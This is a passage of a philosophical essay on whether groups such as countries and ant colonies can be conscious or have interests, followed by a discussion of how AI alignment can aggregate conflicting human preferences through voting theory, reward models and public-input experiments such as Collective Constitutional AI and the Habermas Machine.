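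For the last step, he compares quantities of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Most of what Americans see is the work of other people or of their own past selves. If one three-hundredth of this visual stimulation counts as communication, the total is again 10¹⁴. The fraction is a guess, but its exact value matters little, since a mouse is presumably conscious with fewer than 10⁸ neurons.

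The information also has to guide what the system does. Quantity alone can't be enough, because a very large download is presumably not conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that the United States tracked down Osama bin Laden, moves its army around mountains instead of into them, watches for asteroids, counts its own population and announces its positions to other countries. He thinks this behaviour is at least as intelligent as a small mammal's.

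He leaves open what we should conclude. He may have given grounds to believe that the United States is conscious, only challenged materialists to find plausible criteria that exclude it, or shown that we should not expect a theory of consciousness to cover every possible being. He doesn't claim to know what it would feel like for a country to enforce an embargo, or whether ExxonMobil would be conscious too. In *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014), he recalls emailing prominent materialist philosophers about the idea. About half of those who replied did not rule it out.

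The argument seems strongest as a challenge. Its last step relies on broad descriptions such as "goal-directed" and "self-monitoring", and a critic can reply that consciousness depends on something more specific.

### Is there something special about brains?

The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that experience may require groups of neurons to fire together with millisecond precision, which no country's citizens can match. Schwitzgebel replies that this requirement would force us to deny consciousness to planet-sized aliens whose signals took hours to arrive, even if they behaved much like us.

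A materialist could accept that consequence, since we have never met such aliens and have much evidence about human brains. But the evidence does not clearly favour Clark's suggestion, since, as List notes, people lose consciousness during generalised seizures, when their neurons fire in intense synchrony.

Dennett, in correspondence with Schwitzgebel, objected that calling the United States conscious is more misleading than plainly false, because a country's behaviour and organisation are so unlike a person's that the description invites mistakes. Schwitzgebel replies that we can avoid the mistakes by inferring less, so that when a country is angry we need not suppose its anger feels anything like ours. This reply is fair, but it leaves the claim with little content. Ascribing goals to a country helps us predict what it will do, but it is hard to see what more we could predict by adding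 that it has experiences.

### Conscious wholes with conscious parts

Another reply is that a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts, which Schwitzgebel calls an anti-nesting principle. If this were true, the United States would not be conscious, because Americans are. Hilary Putnam adopted such a principle in 1965 to avoid the conclusion that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single being, but he gave no further argument for it.

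Block offered a counterexample to Putnam's principle. Suppose that tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and each takes over the work of one neuron. You would behave as before and still report that you were conscious, but the principle implies that you would no longer be conscious.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends a narrower principle that avoids this result. On his account, a whole is not conscious if at least one of its parts meets both of these conditions:

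- To play its role, the part must have conscious thoughts about the whole, such as what the whole is or what it should do.
- If no part played a role of this kind, the whole would stop working in the way that would normally make it conscious.

A diplomat cannot negotiate for the United States without thinking about it, and the country could not behave as it does without such people. So Kammerer's principle seems to rule out a conscious United States. The principle does not rule out consciousness in the antheads, whose insects need no idea of the animal they belong to, or in a person whose brain contains Block's tiny creatures.

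In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel writes that he knows of no better defence of an anti-nesting principle, but he has three concerns about it.

He points out that it allows other groups of people to be conscious, which is most of what he wants to show. It may even allow the United States to be conscious. When people think about "the United States", they may mean its government or its land, not the scattered being made up of its residents and perhaps their computers.

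He also thinks the principle makes a group's experience depend on its members' moods. Suppose Leo manages video feeds from an ocean trench for a conscious group. At first he does his job without having heard of the group. Then he learns about it and becomes depressed, and he keeps working only because he doesn't want the group to lose sight of the trench. His thought about the group is now arguably necessary for his work, so the group would stop seeing the trench until he cheered up, even though the feeds and the group's reports hadn't changed. Kammerer could require a stricter kind of necessity. But if he makes it too strict, no part will meet the condition, because functionalists think any task breaks down into steps that need no consciousness.

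Schwitzgebel still worries that the principle may be ad hoc. Kammerer argues that we shouldn't ascribe consciousness to a group if its members' minds already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel answers that cells explain what people do, yet people are conscious, and that mentioning the group sometimes makes an explanation simpler. This resembles the usual reply to Rupert's argument against group beliefs.

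This concern seems the most serious, because the principle needs support besides the result it was meant to produce. The principle would also do little to exclude insect colonies, since a bee can presumably dance for a nest site without thinking about the swarm.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also implies that conscious beings cannot nest, but here the claim is part of a general theory. The theory ties consciousness to how much the parts of a system depend on one another. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, give the steps for finding which units in a network are conscious:

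1. Take a set of units and consider only the effects they have on one another.
2. Find the specific cause and effect that the set's present state picks out.
3. Divide the set into parts wherever this makes the least difference, and measure how much information is lost. The result is the set's integrated information.
4. Do the same for overlapping sets, and select the one with the highest value.

Step 4 applies Tononi's exclusion postulate. Every experience is definite, in that it contains what it contains and nothing more. Tononi infers that whatever has the experience must also consist of a definite set of units. The set with the highest value is conscious, and sets that overlap it are not.

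We can try this out with a simpler measure that List takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose Alice and Bob are each just a pair of lights. At every step, each of Alice's lights copies the previous state of her other light, except that her second light takes the opposite state if both of Bob's lights were on. Bob's lights respond to Alice's in the same way.

To measure how much Alice depends on Bob, we set his lights at random and see how unpredictable hers become. His two lights are both on a quarter of the time, which gives an uncertainty of 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Bob depends on Alice to the same degree, so dividing the pair into Alice and Bob gives a total of 1.62. If we instead divide Alice into her two lights, the total is 2, because each light depends completely on the other. Alice and Bob each score 2 while the pair scores only 1.62, so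 by the exclusion postulate, Alice and Bob would be conscious and the pair would not.

List thinks real organisations resemble this pair, for three reasons. Departments in large organisations depend more on their own staff than on other departments. If some members of a board of directors began to act at random, the board would still keep much of its order, because the other members would respond sensibly. And most of an organisation's information processing happens inside people's heads. He concludes that a company has far less integrated information than a mouse's brain, so the company has almost no experience. If we add the exclusion postulate, it has none, because its members' brains have more integrated information than it does.

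Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but it appears to be much less integrated and seems not to produce consciousness. A magnetic pulse to the cortex produces a complex, widespread response in a conscious person, but a local or uniform one in someone who has lost consciousness. However, Aaronson has described a system that would score very highly on integration while only performing a mechanical calculation. List can accept this because he only needs high integration to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient.

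The exclusion postulate is harder to defend. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the country's integration approaches that of a human brain. One more ballot pushes the country's integration above the voters', and under the postulate they all lose consciousness at once, though they go on talking and acting as before. He also finds it odd that Tononi would grant a tiny amount of consciousness to a photodiode but none to a group of people.

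List's other argument doesn't need the postulate, but it rests on estimates because nobody can yet calculate the value for a whole brain, let alone a company. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that he rejects group consciousness too quickly, since a group could in principle have enough integration. List agrees that a science-fiction group might, so this objection leaves his doubts about present companies mostly intact. His co-author Pettit seems more open to group consciousness. In his post *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel describes Pettit as endorsing a mild form of it, but finds Pettit's exact commitments unclear.

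### Do the members do all the thinking?

List's point about processing inside people's heads resembles an objection that David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel without endorsing it. If an anthead had two small people in its hump instead of ten million insects, and they steered it by talking to each other, each of them would be conscious, but few of us would think that the anthead had a third stream of experience. Perhaps the United States' abilities likewise come mostly from what its people can do and only slightly from how they interact.

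Schwitzgebel answers that the objection needs two bold claims: that the United States has no complex ability that arises mainly from people's interactions, and that no conscious being could owe the relevant abilities mainly to its parts. But a rabbit may detect a snake largely through its visual system, which then passes the result to the rest of the animal. He adds that although two people talking exchange little information, 300 million exchange a great deal.

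The objection is stronger against some groups than others. The court that found a defendant liable, although most of its judges disagreed, had a view of its own, but the judges did almost all the reasoning and the court only counted votes. In a *Temnothorax* colony, ants that each apply a simple standard can together compare nests that no single ant has compared. By this measure, an ant colony is a better candidate for consciousness than a court, even though a court deals with much harder questions.

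### The ant colony as a test case

In *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, Friedman and Søvik (2019) propose applying theories of consciousness to ant colonies to learn about the theories, because no current theory is reliable enough to settle whether a colony is conscious. They find that colonies meet many of the prerequisites for conscious awareness that humans and worker honeybees meet.

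They argue, for example, that an illusion could fool a colony without fooling any worker. Similarly, when an illusion fools a person, it makes no sense to say that it fooled one of the person's neurons. The magazine Prospect describes a possible case in which ants walk in single file along an edge of the Kanizsa triangle, a figure in which people see a triangle whose outline hasn't been drawn. It also reports a proposal to study the emotional states of colonies by training the colonies with positive and negative reinforcement. Such experiments could reveal errors and habits that belong to the colony as a whole, but they would not show that the colony feels anything.

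The main theories imply different answers for insect colonies. The answers below are rough because most of these theories were designed for humans or other animals.

| What consciousness requires | Does an insect colony have it? |
|---|---|
| Goals and a picture of the world | Yes, when choosing a nest |
| Thoughts about one's own mental states | There is no sign of this |
| Neurons firing in close synchrony | Not across the colony |
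| Information available throughout the system | Perhaps, when a swarm chooses a home |
| More integration than any of its parts | Probably not, if ants' brains are more integrated |

List suggests that a theory should get the clear cases right before we trust it on groups. It should count people, chimpanzees and dogs as conscious, and exclude tables and engines. A theory that requires only goals and a picture of the world might include thermostats, while one that requires thoughts about one's own mental states would probably exclude most mammals. The remaining theories still disagree about colonies. Since we don't know independently whether a colony is conscious, we can work out what each theory implies about colonies, but we can't use that to tell whether the theory is true.

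### What might it be like to be a colony?

In *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, Roelofs (2019) argues that ants being conscious would not prevent their colony from being conscious too. In a later chapter, published in the collection *As colônias de formigas são conscientes?* (Fonseca and Cichoski, 2025), Roelofs assumes for the sake of argument that colonies are conscious and considers what their experience would be like.

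On this account, a colony's nervous system consists of the ants' nervous systems and the signals between them. The colony has experiences by sharing those of its ants, to the extent that they respond to the rest of the colony, influence it and work together. Suppose many ants notice that food is running out and release chemicals that prompt others to forage. Each ant also sees the path ahead and the ants nearby, but these details have no wider effect. The colony would mostly experience hunger.

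Roelofs thinks a bee swarm choosing a home is the most promising case of conscious perception in a colony. One reason comes from global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Nearly all the dancers in a swarm eventually dance for the best site. A scout may notice a cavity's size, temperature and colour, but her dance conveys only its distance, direction and quality, so the swarm's perception would be much simpler than hers. Foraging bees spread out among many flowers instead of converging on one site. A honeybee colony might therefore spend most of the year in something like unconsciousness and become fully aware only when choosing a home.

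Ants that follow scent trails usually read them one step at a time, so they are weaker candidates for this kind of perception. Their colonies may instead have something like feelings. When an enemy attacks, an alarm signal both indicates the danger and prompts ants to fight or move the eggs, much as fear changes what an animal notices and does.

These suggestions make the hypothesis more specific, but they aren't evidence for it. We could explain the foraging and the alarm just as well without assuming that the ants or the colony feel anything.

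### Would a group's interests count?

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit hold that groups matter morally only through their effects on individuals. They think a company can be responsible for an oil spill but should have a right only if that right serves individual people or perhaps individual animals. A right to make contracts easily passes this test. In *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court ruled that companies' free-speech rights prevent the government from restricting their spending on political campaigns. On List and Pettit's view, companies should have such rights only if people are better off as a result.

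Briggs (2012) thought they had not shown why only people's interests should count for their own sake if groups are agents in the same sense as people. One could conclude instead that having goals is enough for moral standing, with or without experience. List answers that this kind of moral standing requires the capacity for experience, which people have and companies almost entirely lack.

The view that goals are enough is hard to defend for simple agents. The system that waters plants acts as if it wants healthy ferns, but nobody wrongs it by unplugging it. Defenders could add requirements, such as long-term plans or an ability to weigh reasons. Many companies would then qualify, but defenders would still need to explain why frustrating a plan is bad if nobody feels or cares about the result. List's answer has a different weakness. It depends on his doubts about group consciousness, and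 if Schwitzgebel is right, some groups meet List's requirement.

Suppose the owners of a company close it, pay its debts and find every employee an equally good job, and no one is left worse off. List and Pettit then have no reason to object. Someone who thinks having goals is enough for a company's interests to count must say that its plans to expand were still a reason not to close it. If the company was conscious, closing it also ended its experiences.

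Suppose a gardener destroys a nest and kills 10,000 ants. On List and Pettit's view, the harm depends on whether ants can suffer and on the effects on other individuals. If having goals is enough to matter morally, the colony's pursuit of a good home counts even if no ant feels anything. If the colony is conscious, its suffering matters too, but we have to decide whether to add it to the ants' suffering.

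### Counting the same interests twice

Suppose each of the 10,000 ants suffers 1 unit of pain. If the colony's pain simply consists of the ants' pains, the total is 10,000. Adding another 10,000 for the colony would count the same pains twice. Roelofs argues that we should probably treat colonies this way. They may matter morally, but on this view there is nothing to add for the colony once all the ants have been counted.

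This conclusion depends on how good and bad feelings combine. If the value of an experience is the sum of its pleasant and unpleasant elements, a colony that shares all its elements with its ants adds no value beyond theirs. If the value depends on how the elements fit together, a colony could in principle feel well while its ants felt bad, and we would have to weigh the colony's interests against the ants'. Roelofs sees little reason to think this happens in practice, because although an ant may suffer when it sacrifices itself for the colony, the many other ants benefit.

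Splitting up an ant colony while keeping every ant as comfortable as before would lose nothing of value if the colony's value is just the sum of its ants' values. If its value depends on the whole colony, the split may lose something even though no ant is worse off, and counting that loss would not be double counting.

The same worry applies to companies, even if they feel nothing. If a closure costs 100 shareholders 10,000 dollars each, adding a million-dollar loss for the company would count the same money twice. But the worker-owned company that decided to buy a guard against electrocution had a goal that all its members opposed. If it closes before buying the guard, counting the members' losses doesn't count that frustrated goal. We can ignore it only by arguing that goals don't matter unless someone feels or cares about the result.

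Some systems may have no definite number of minds. In another chapter of Fonseca and Cichoski's collection, Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson discuss a central computer connected to many robots, like one in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. They argue that when a robot reports to the computer that it sees smoke, there may be no fact about whether one mind is noticing its own experience or one mind is telling another. The collection's introduction mentions that groups of AI agents might form a conscious collective mind. If such a group had no definite number of minds, we could not use a rule that gave each mind equal weight to decide how much weight the group should get.

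Humanity as a whole is a weaker candidate for consciousness than the United States. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States probably does more things than any individual person, but he suggests that this may not be true of all humanity. So even if some countries had interests beyond those of their members, it would not follow that humanity does too.

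## Can an AI be aligned with humanity if humanity has no single will?

If humanity has no interests beyond those of its members, an AI system that serves humanity must serve about eight billion people who want different things. The system can't always resolve these differences by doing what most people want, because majorities can contradict themselves.

Suppose humanity consists of three equal groups, and a very capable AI system can work first on health, climate or education.

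| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Health | Climate | Education |
| Group 2 | Climate | Education | Health |
| Group 3 | Education | Health | Climate |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer health to climate, groups 1 and 2 prefer climate to education, and groups 2 and 3 prefer education to health. Whichever project the system does first, two-thirds of humanity would prefer the same alternative. Voting on two projects at a time doesn't help, because the order of the votes decides the result. If people first choose between health and climate, health wins and then loses to education. If they start with climate and education, climate wins and then loses to health. As in the discursive dilemma, the majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each group's are consistent.

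### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a better voting rule would solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to what any rule can do. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society, and he set these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
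- **A complete and transitive result:** society compares every pair of options, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does society.
- **Independence:** society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, so their opinions of C make no difference.
- **No dictator:** there is no single person whose preferences society always follows.

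No rule meets all five. The proof uses the same cycle of preferences. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do. Unanimity makes humanity as a whole decisive.

Suppose some group gets its way on A over B when everyone else disagrees. Let its members rank A first, B second and C third, while everyone else puts B above both A and C. Society puts A above B because the group gets its way, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must put A above C. We assumed nothing about how the others rank A against C, so by independence the group gets its way on A over C whatever they think. Similar arguments cover the other pairs, so the group is decisive.

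Suppose we split any decisive group in two and give one part group 1's ranking from the table, the other part group 2's, and everyone else group 3's. Society must prefer climate to education, because the whole decisive group does. If society ranks health at least as high as climate, it must rank health above education, which only the first part wants. If it ranks climate above health, it does what only the second part wants. In either case, one part gets its way against everyone else, so it is decisive by itself. We can keep splitting until the decisive group has only one member, who is a dictator.

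### Ways round the theorem

Arrow's rules use only rankings. If we also know how strongly people feel, we can add up their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose group 1 gives its first, second and third choices 10, 9 and 0 points, and the other groups give theirs 10, 5 and 0. Climate wins with 19 points, against 15 for each of the other options. But this works only if everyone's points are worth the same. If a point for group 3 is worth two of anyone else's, education wins with 25. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of a common unit questionable and warn that people could gain influence by overstating how strongly they feel.

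Cycles also disappear if everyone's preferences fit on a single scale. Suppose people are deciding how cautious an AI system should be, and each person has a favourite level of caution and likes other levels less the further they are from it. In the 1940s the economist Duncan Black showed that the middle person's favourite then beats every other level in a majority vote. Health, climate and education do not fit on such a scale, because whichever we put in the middle is some group's last choice. An AI system serving all of humanity would face many questions that do not fit on one either.

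A society can also leave some decisions to chance. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or lottery beats it by majority on average. In the cycle, each project gets a one-third chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can train a language model towards such a lottery through Nash learning from human feedback, in which versions of the model compete for people's approval. But whichever project is drawn, two-thirds of people will prefer some other project. And when one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so 51 percent of people can get their way every time.

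### Training as a hidden election

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns a score r for each answer from these choices. The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the chance that someone prefers answer y to answer z at

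1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives a 73 percent chance. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

This model has one score per answer, so it treats disagreement as random error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people really disagree, the scores can rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and each answer has its own score.

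Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers the score if it wins less often. The scores stop changing when the predicted and actual average win rates match, so answers that win more often on average end up with higher scores.

Suppose 55 percent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives an answer 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place.

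| Answer | Points from the 55% | Points from the 45% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

A beats B by 55 to 45 head to head, but B wins the Borda count by 145 to 110. If we remove the third option, C, A wins the Borda count, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition.

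B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45 percent of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics think this rewards blandness. It seems harder to defend letting the winner depend on technical choices that few people would recognise as choices between voting rules.

For example, developers often record only which answer the majority preferred in each pair. This turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins one, so A now comes first.

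Duplicate answers can also change the result. Suppose 70 of 100 people rank the answers A, B, C and the other 30 rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives an answer 1 point each time a person ranks it above another answer, so A beats B by 140 to 130. If we add a paraphrase of C that everyone considers just as good as C, B beats A by 230 to 210. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives answers less weight when many similar ones exist, though someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

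People can also gain by lying. In the first example, if the 55 percent pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, so A wins, as they wanted.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users. Suppose that information about a grant for poorer students wastes the time of 80 percent of users, a loss of 1 point each, and is worth 20 points to each of the rest. Including it would gain users 3.2 points on average, but 80 percent prefer answers without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. If the information were worth only 2 points to the poorer students, including it would lose users 0.4 points on average, yet everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons,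 even with unlimited data. But Halpern and colleagues later reported that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how different types of people value the answers.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

Real reward models must score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from an answer's features instead of storing a separate score for each one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, asked whether the resulting rankings meet two basic standards:

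- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it does so.

They studied linear reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of features, and proved that the usual ways of training them can violate both standards.

This example shows how a model can violate the first. Sixty percent of people like detail and accuracy equally. The other 40 percent dislike detail and like accuracy half as much as they dislike detail.

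| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 4th | 1st |
| X | 1 | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 2nd | 4th |
| Z | 2 | 1.01 | 1st | 3rd |

Everyone prefers Z to Y because Z is slightly more accurate. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to an equal number of comparisons of each pair scores Y slightly higher than Z, because it gives detail a weight of about 0.29 and accuracy a weight of about −0.07. The best overall fit puts X 0.22 points above W, and Y 0.29 points above X. Y has one more unit of detail than X and the same accuracy, so the weight on detail must be about 0.29. X has one more unit of both detail and accuracy than W, so the two weights must add up to about 0.22, which makes the weight on accuracy negative.

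The gap between Y and Z is tiny here, but Halpern and colleagues point out that further training can turn small differences in score into large differences in a language model's output. They also caution that developers often train the features along with the weights, so the linear model is a simplification. The theorem shows that a reward model can contradict a preference everyone shares, but it doesn't show how often real reward models do so.

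Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that meets both standards. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that would still allow a linear model to respect every unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The rule assumes that a linear model could reproduce each person's ranking.

Later work has tried to relax this assumption or use more flexible models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports Hollender and Kraiczy's result that models with polynomial scores can still violate both standards. Suitably balanced comparisons restore Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. Nasipuri and colleagues add a small correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest total correction that meets both standards. Because these corrections exist only for answers in the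 data, the researchers also developed a method for finding better weights to use on new answers. On one real dataset, this method produced 16 percent fewer violations than ordinary training.

### What does adding up individuals leave out?

Some goods exist only for a group. Suppose 10,000 people speak a small language. Each gains 2 points a year by using an AI assistant in English instead, but would lose 5 points a year if the language died out. One person's choice hardly affects the language, so everyone prefers the English answers. If they all switch, the language dies and each of them is 3 points worse off. A reward model trained on their choices would favour English and help bring about this loss, as happened with the fishing crews and their second boats.

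A court works only if most people obey rulings they dislike. Someone who loses a case may prefer an AI system that helps him avoid paying, even if he wants courts to work in general.

The problem in these examples comes more from the questions than from adding up the answers. If we asked the speakers to compare a future with their language and one without it, their answers would support keeping it. Adding up the answers leaves out the language itself only if the language matters apart from what it does for people, which depends on whether groups have moral standing. But real surveys can ask questions that are too narrow. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of how people want the company's models to behave, acknowledges that its questions revealed preferences about particular prompts but may not have covered wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion.

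People who are not yet born cannot compare answers. A developer could estimate their interests, but an AI system's actions may affect how many people there will be and what they will want. If one policy leads to 9 billion people with an average welfare of 10, and another to 12 billion with an average of 8, the second has the higher total (96 billion against 90 billion) but the lower average. We cannot learn by surveying living people what future people would have chosen, or whether the total or the average matters.

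People may also change their minds when they think further. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked a representative group of UK residents about asylum before and after discussions mediated by an AI system. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. An AI system that followed the majority would have done opposite things before and after the discussions. Someone has to decide which view counts, and the later one isn't automatically better, since the participants heard no expert testimony.

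### Four proposed targets

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, proposed a target called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, then act where those wishes agreed. This takes reflection seriously and avoids locking in today's mistakes. But people's wishes may never agree, and the result may depend on how the system models their reflection. For example, a person might reach a different conclusion about a policy depending on whether she hears the case for it or against it first. Nobody could easily check the answer, because the people whose wishes count would be hypothetical.

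*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, proposes a more practical programme. Developers would deliberately decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers, using voting theory to compare methods. For example, the ranked pairs rule resolves a cycle by ignoring the majority with the smallest margin. The main objection is that voting theory can identify each rule's faults but can't settle which ones to accept. If 55 percent of people rank three options A, B, C and 45 percent rank them B, C, A, Copeland's rule picks A and the Borda count picks B, so people who disagree about A and B may also disagree about which rule to use.

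Another approach is to treat people, or the states that represent them, as principals who bargain over what the AI system will do. In John Nash's solution, they choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If Alice and Bob divide 100, and would otherwise get 40 and nothing, Alice gets 70 and Bob gets 30. Everyone has a reason to accept such a deal, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee. But Alice gets more only because she would have more without a deal. A powerful country would do well for the same reason, whereas future people, who cannot refuse anything, would depend on someone else to bargain for them.

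*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that preferences and utility functions are too crude a description of what people care about. It calls for "thick" models of value, which would separate lasting values from passing wants and represent the social setting in which people choose. Such a model might reflect that the speakers value their language even though each of them picks the English answer. But it can be hard to tell which values are lasting. If someone says she values honesty but regularly prefers flattering answers, a developer who ignores that preference may be respecting her values or imposing his own. People also disagree about values, so this approach would still need a way to combine them.

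The social-choice programme seems the most useful of these for systems developers are building now, because they can publish a rule in advance and others can test it. But a rule can only combine the information it receives. If people answered too hastily or considered only themselves, a better voting rule won't fix that.

### Asking the public

Several AI companies have tried to find out what the public wants. Anthropic trains its models with a written list of principles it calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to write one with public input. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127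 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

A program sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other, and accepted statements that scored at least about 0.72. A statement would pass if 90 percent of each group agreed with it (0.81), but not if all of one group and only 60 percent of the other did (0.60).

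*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. The formula stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it does not protect a minority spread across both groups. If 10 percent of each group strongly object to a statement, the statement still scores 0.81 and passes.

The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. However, Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not studied how closely such models follow particular principles.

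The experiment found some common ground among these Americans, but it did so by discarding the statements they disagreed on. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off. An AI system still has to respond when a user asks about one of the disputed issues.

The AI mediator in the British experiments is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and was built at Google DeepMind. Participants, usually in groups of five, privately write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and returns the winning statement. Participants then criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions.

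The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. In one, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn bonuses, but they weren't professionals.

The discussions also changed people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, but it did not grow when participants only read and rated one another's opinions. In one set of groups, the proportion with all members on the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Opinions moved towards the initial majority more often than towards the minority, even though the revised statements gave minority views more weight (0.36) than the minority's share of the group (0.29).

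The machine therefore helped to make a common view as well as find one. Some evidence suggests it did not simply push people towards its own opinions. In the representative group of 200 people, separate discussions tended to move opinion in the same direction on five of nine questions, and the researchers found no link between these shifts and any slant in the machine's statements. The shared direction slightly supports the hope, behind coherent extrapolated volition, that reflection makes people agree more. But opinion on Brexit did not move, and three one-hour sessions in one country are weak evidence of what humanity would conclude after long reflection.

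For its 2025 survey, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers per prompt. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

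The 80 percent figure could mean that everyone accepts the Spec's verdict on four questions out of five, or that four-fifths of people accept all of it and one-fifth reject all of it. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, then adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. The survey thus averaged over much of the disagreement, and OpenAI kept the final decision. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

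### What has 2026 added?

Recent work has focused more on what these methods should aim for than on finding a larger common will. Tessler, Evans and colleagues stress that the Habermas Machine's designers can choose how to count its simulated votes, and could deliberately give minorities more influence. The rules tried in an earlier version ranged from counting everyone equally to counting only the person who disagreed most. The same opinions might therefore lead to different "common ground", depending on the rule.

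*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from a critic named Volpe, that seeking consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. This matters for alignment because a system that rewards agreement may favour vague statements that people can accept for incompatible reasons. In the experiments, outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements, which only partly answers this concern.

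People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical about AI. If sceptics stay away, the remaining participants may agree more easily, but they will be less representative.

Another obstacle is time, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could let far more people take part, but unlike participants in the British experiments, they would not have heard each other's arguments or changed their own minds, so they may reject a compromise their representatives reach.

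### More than one answer

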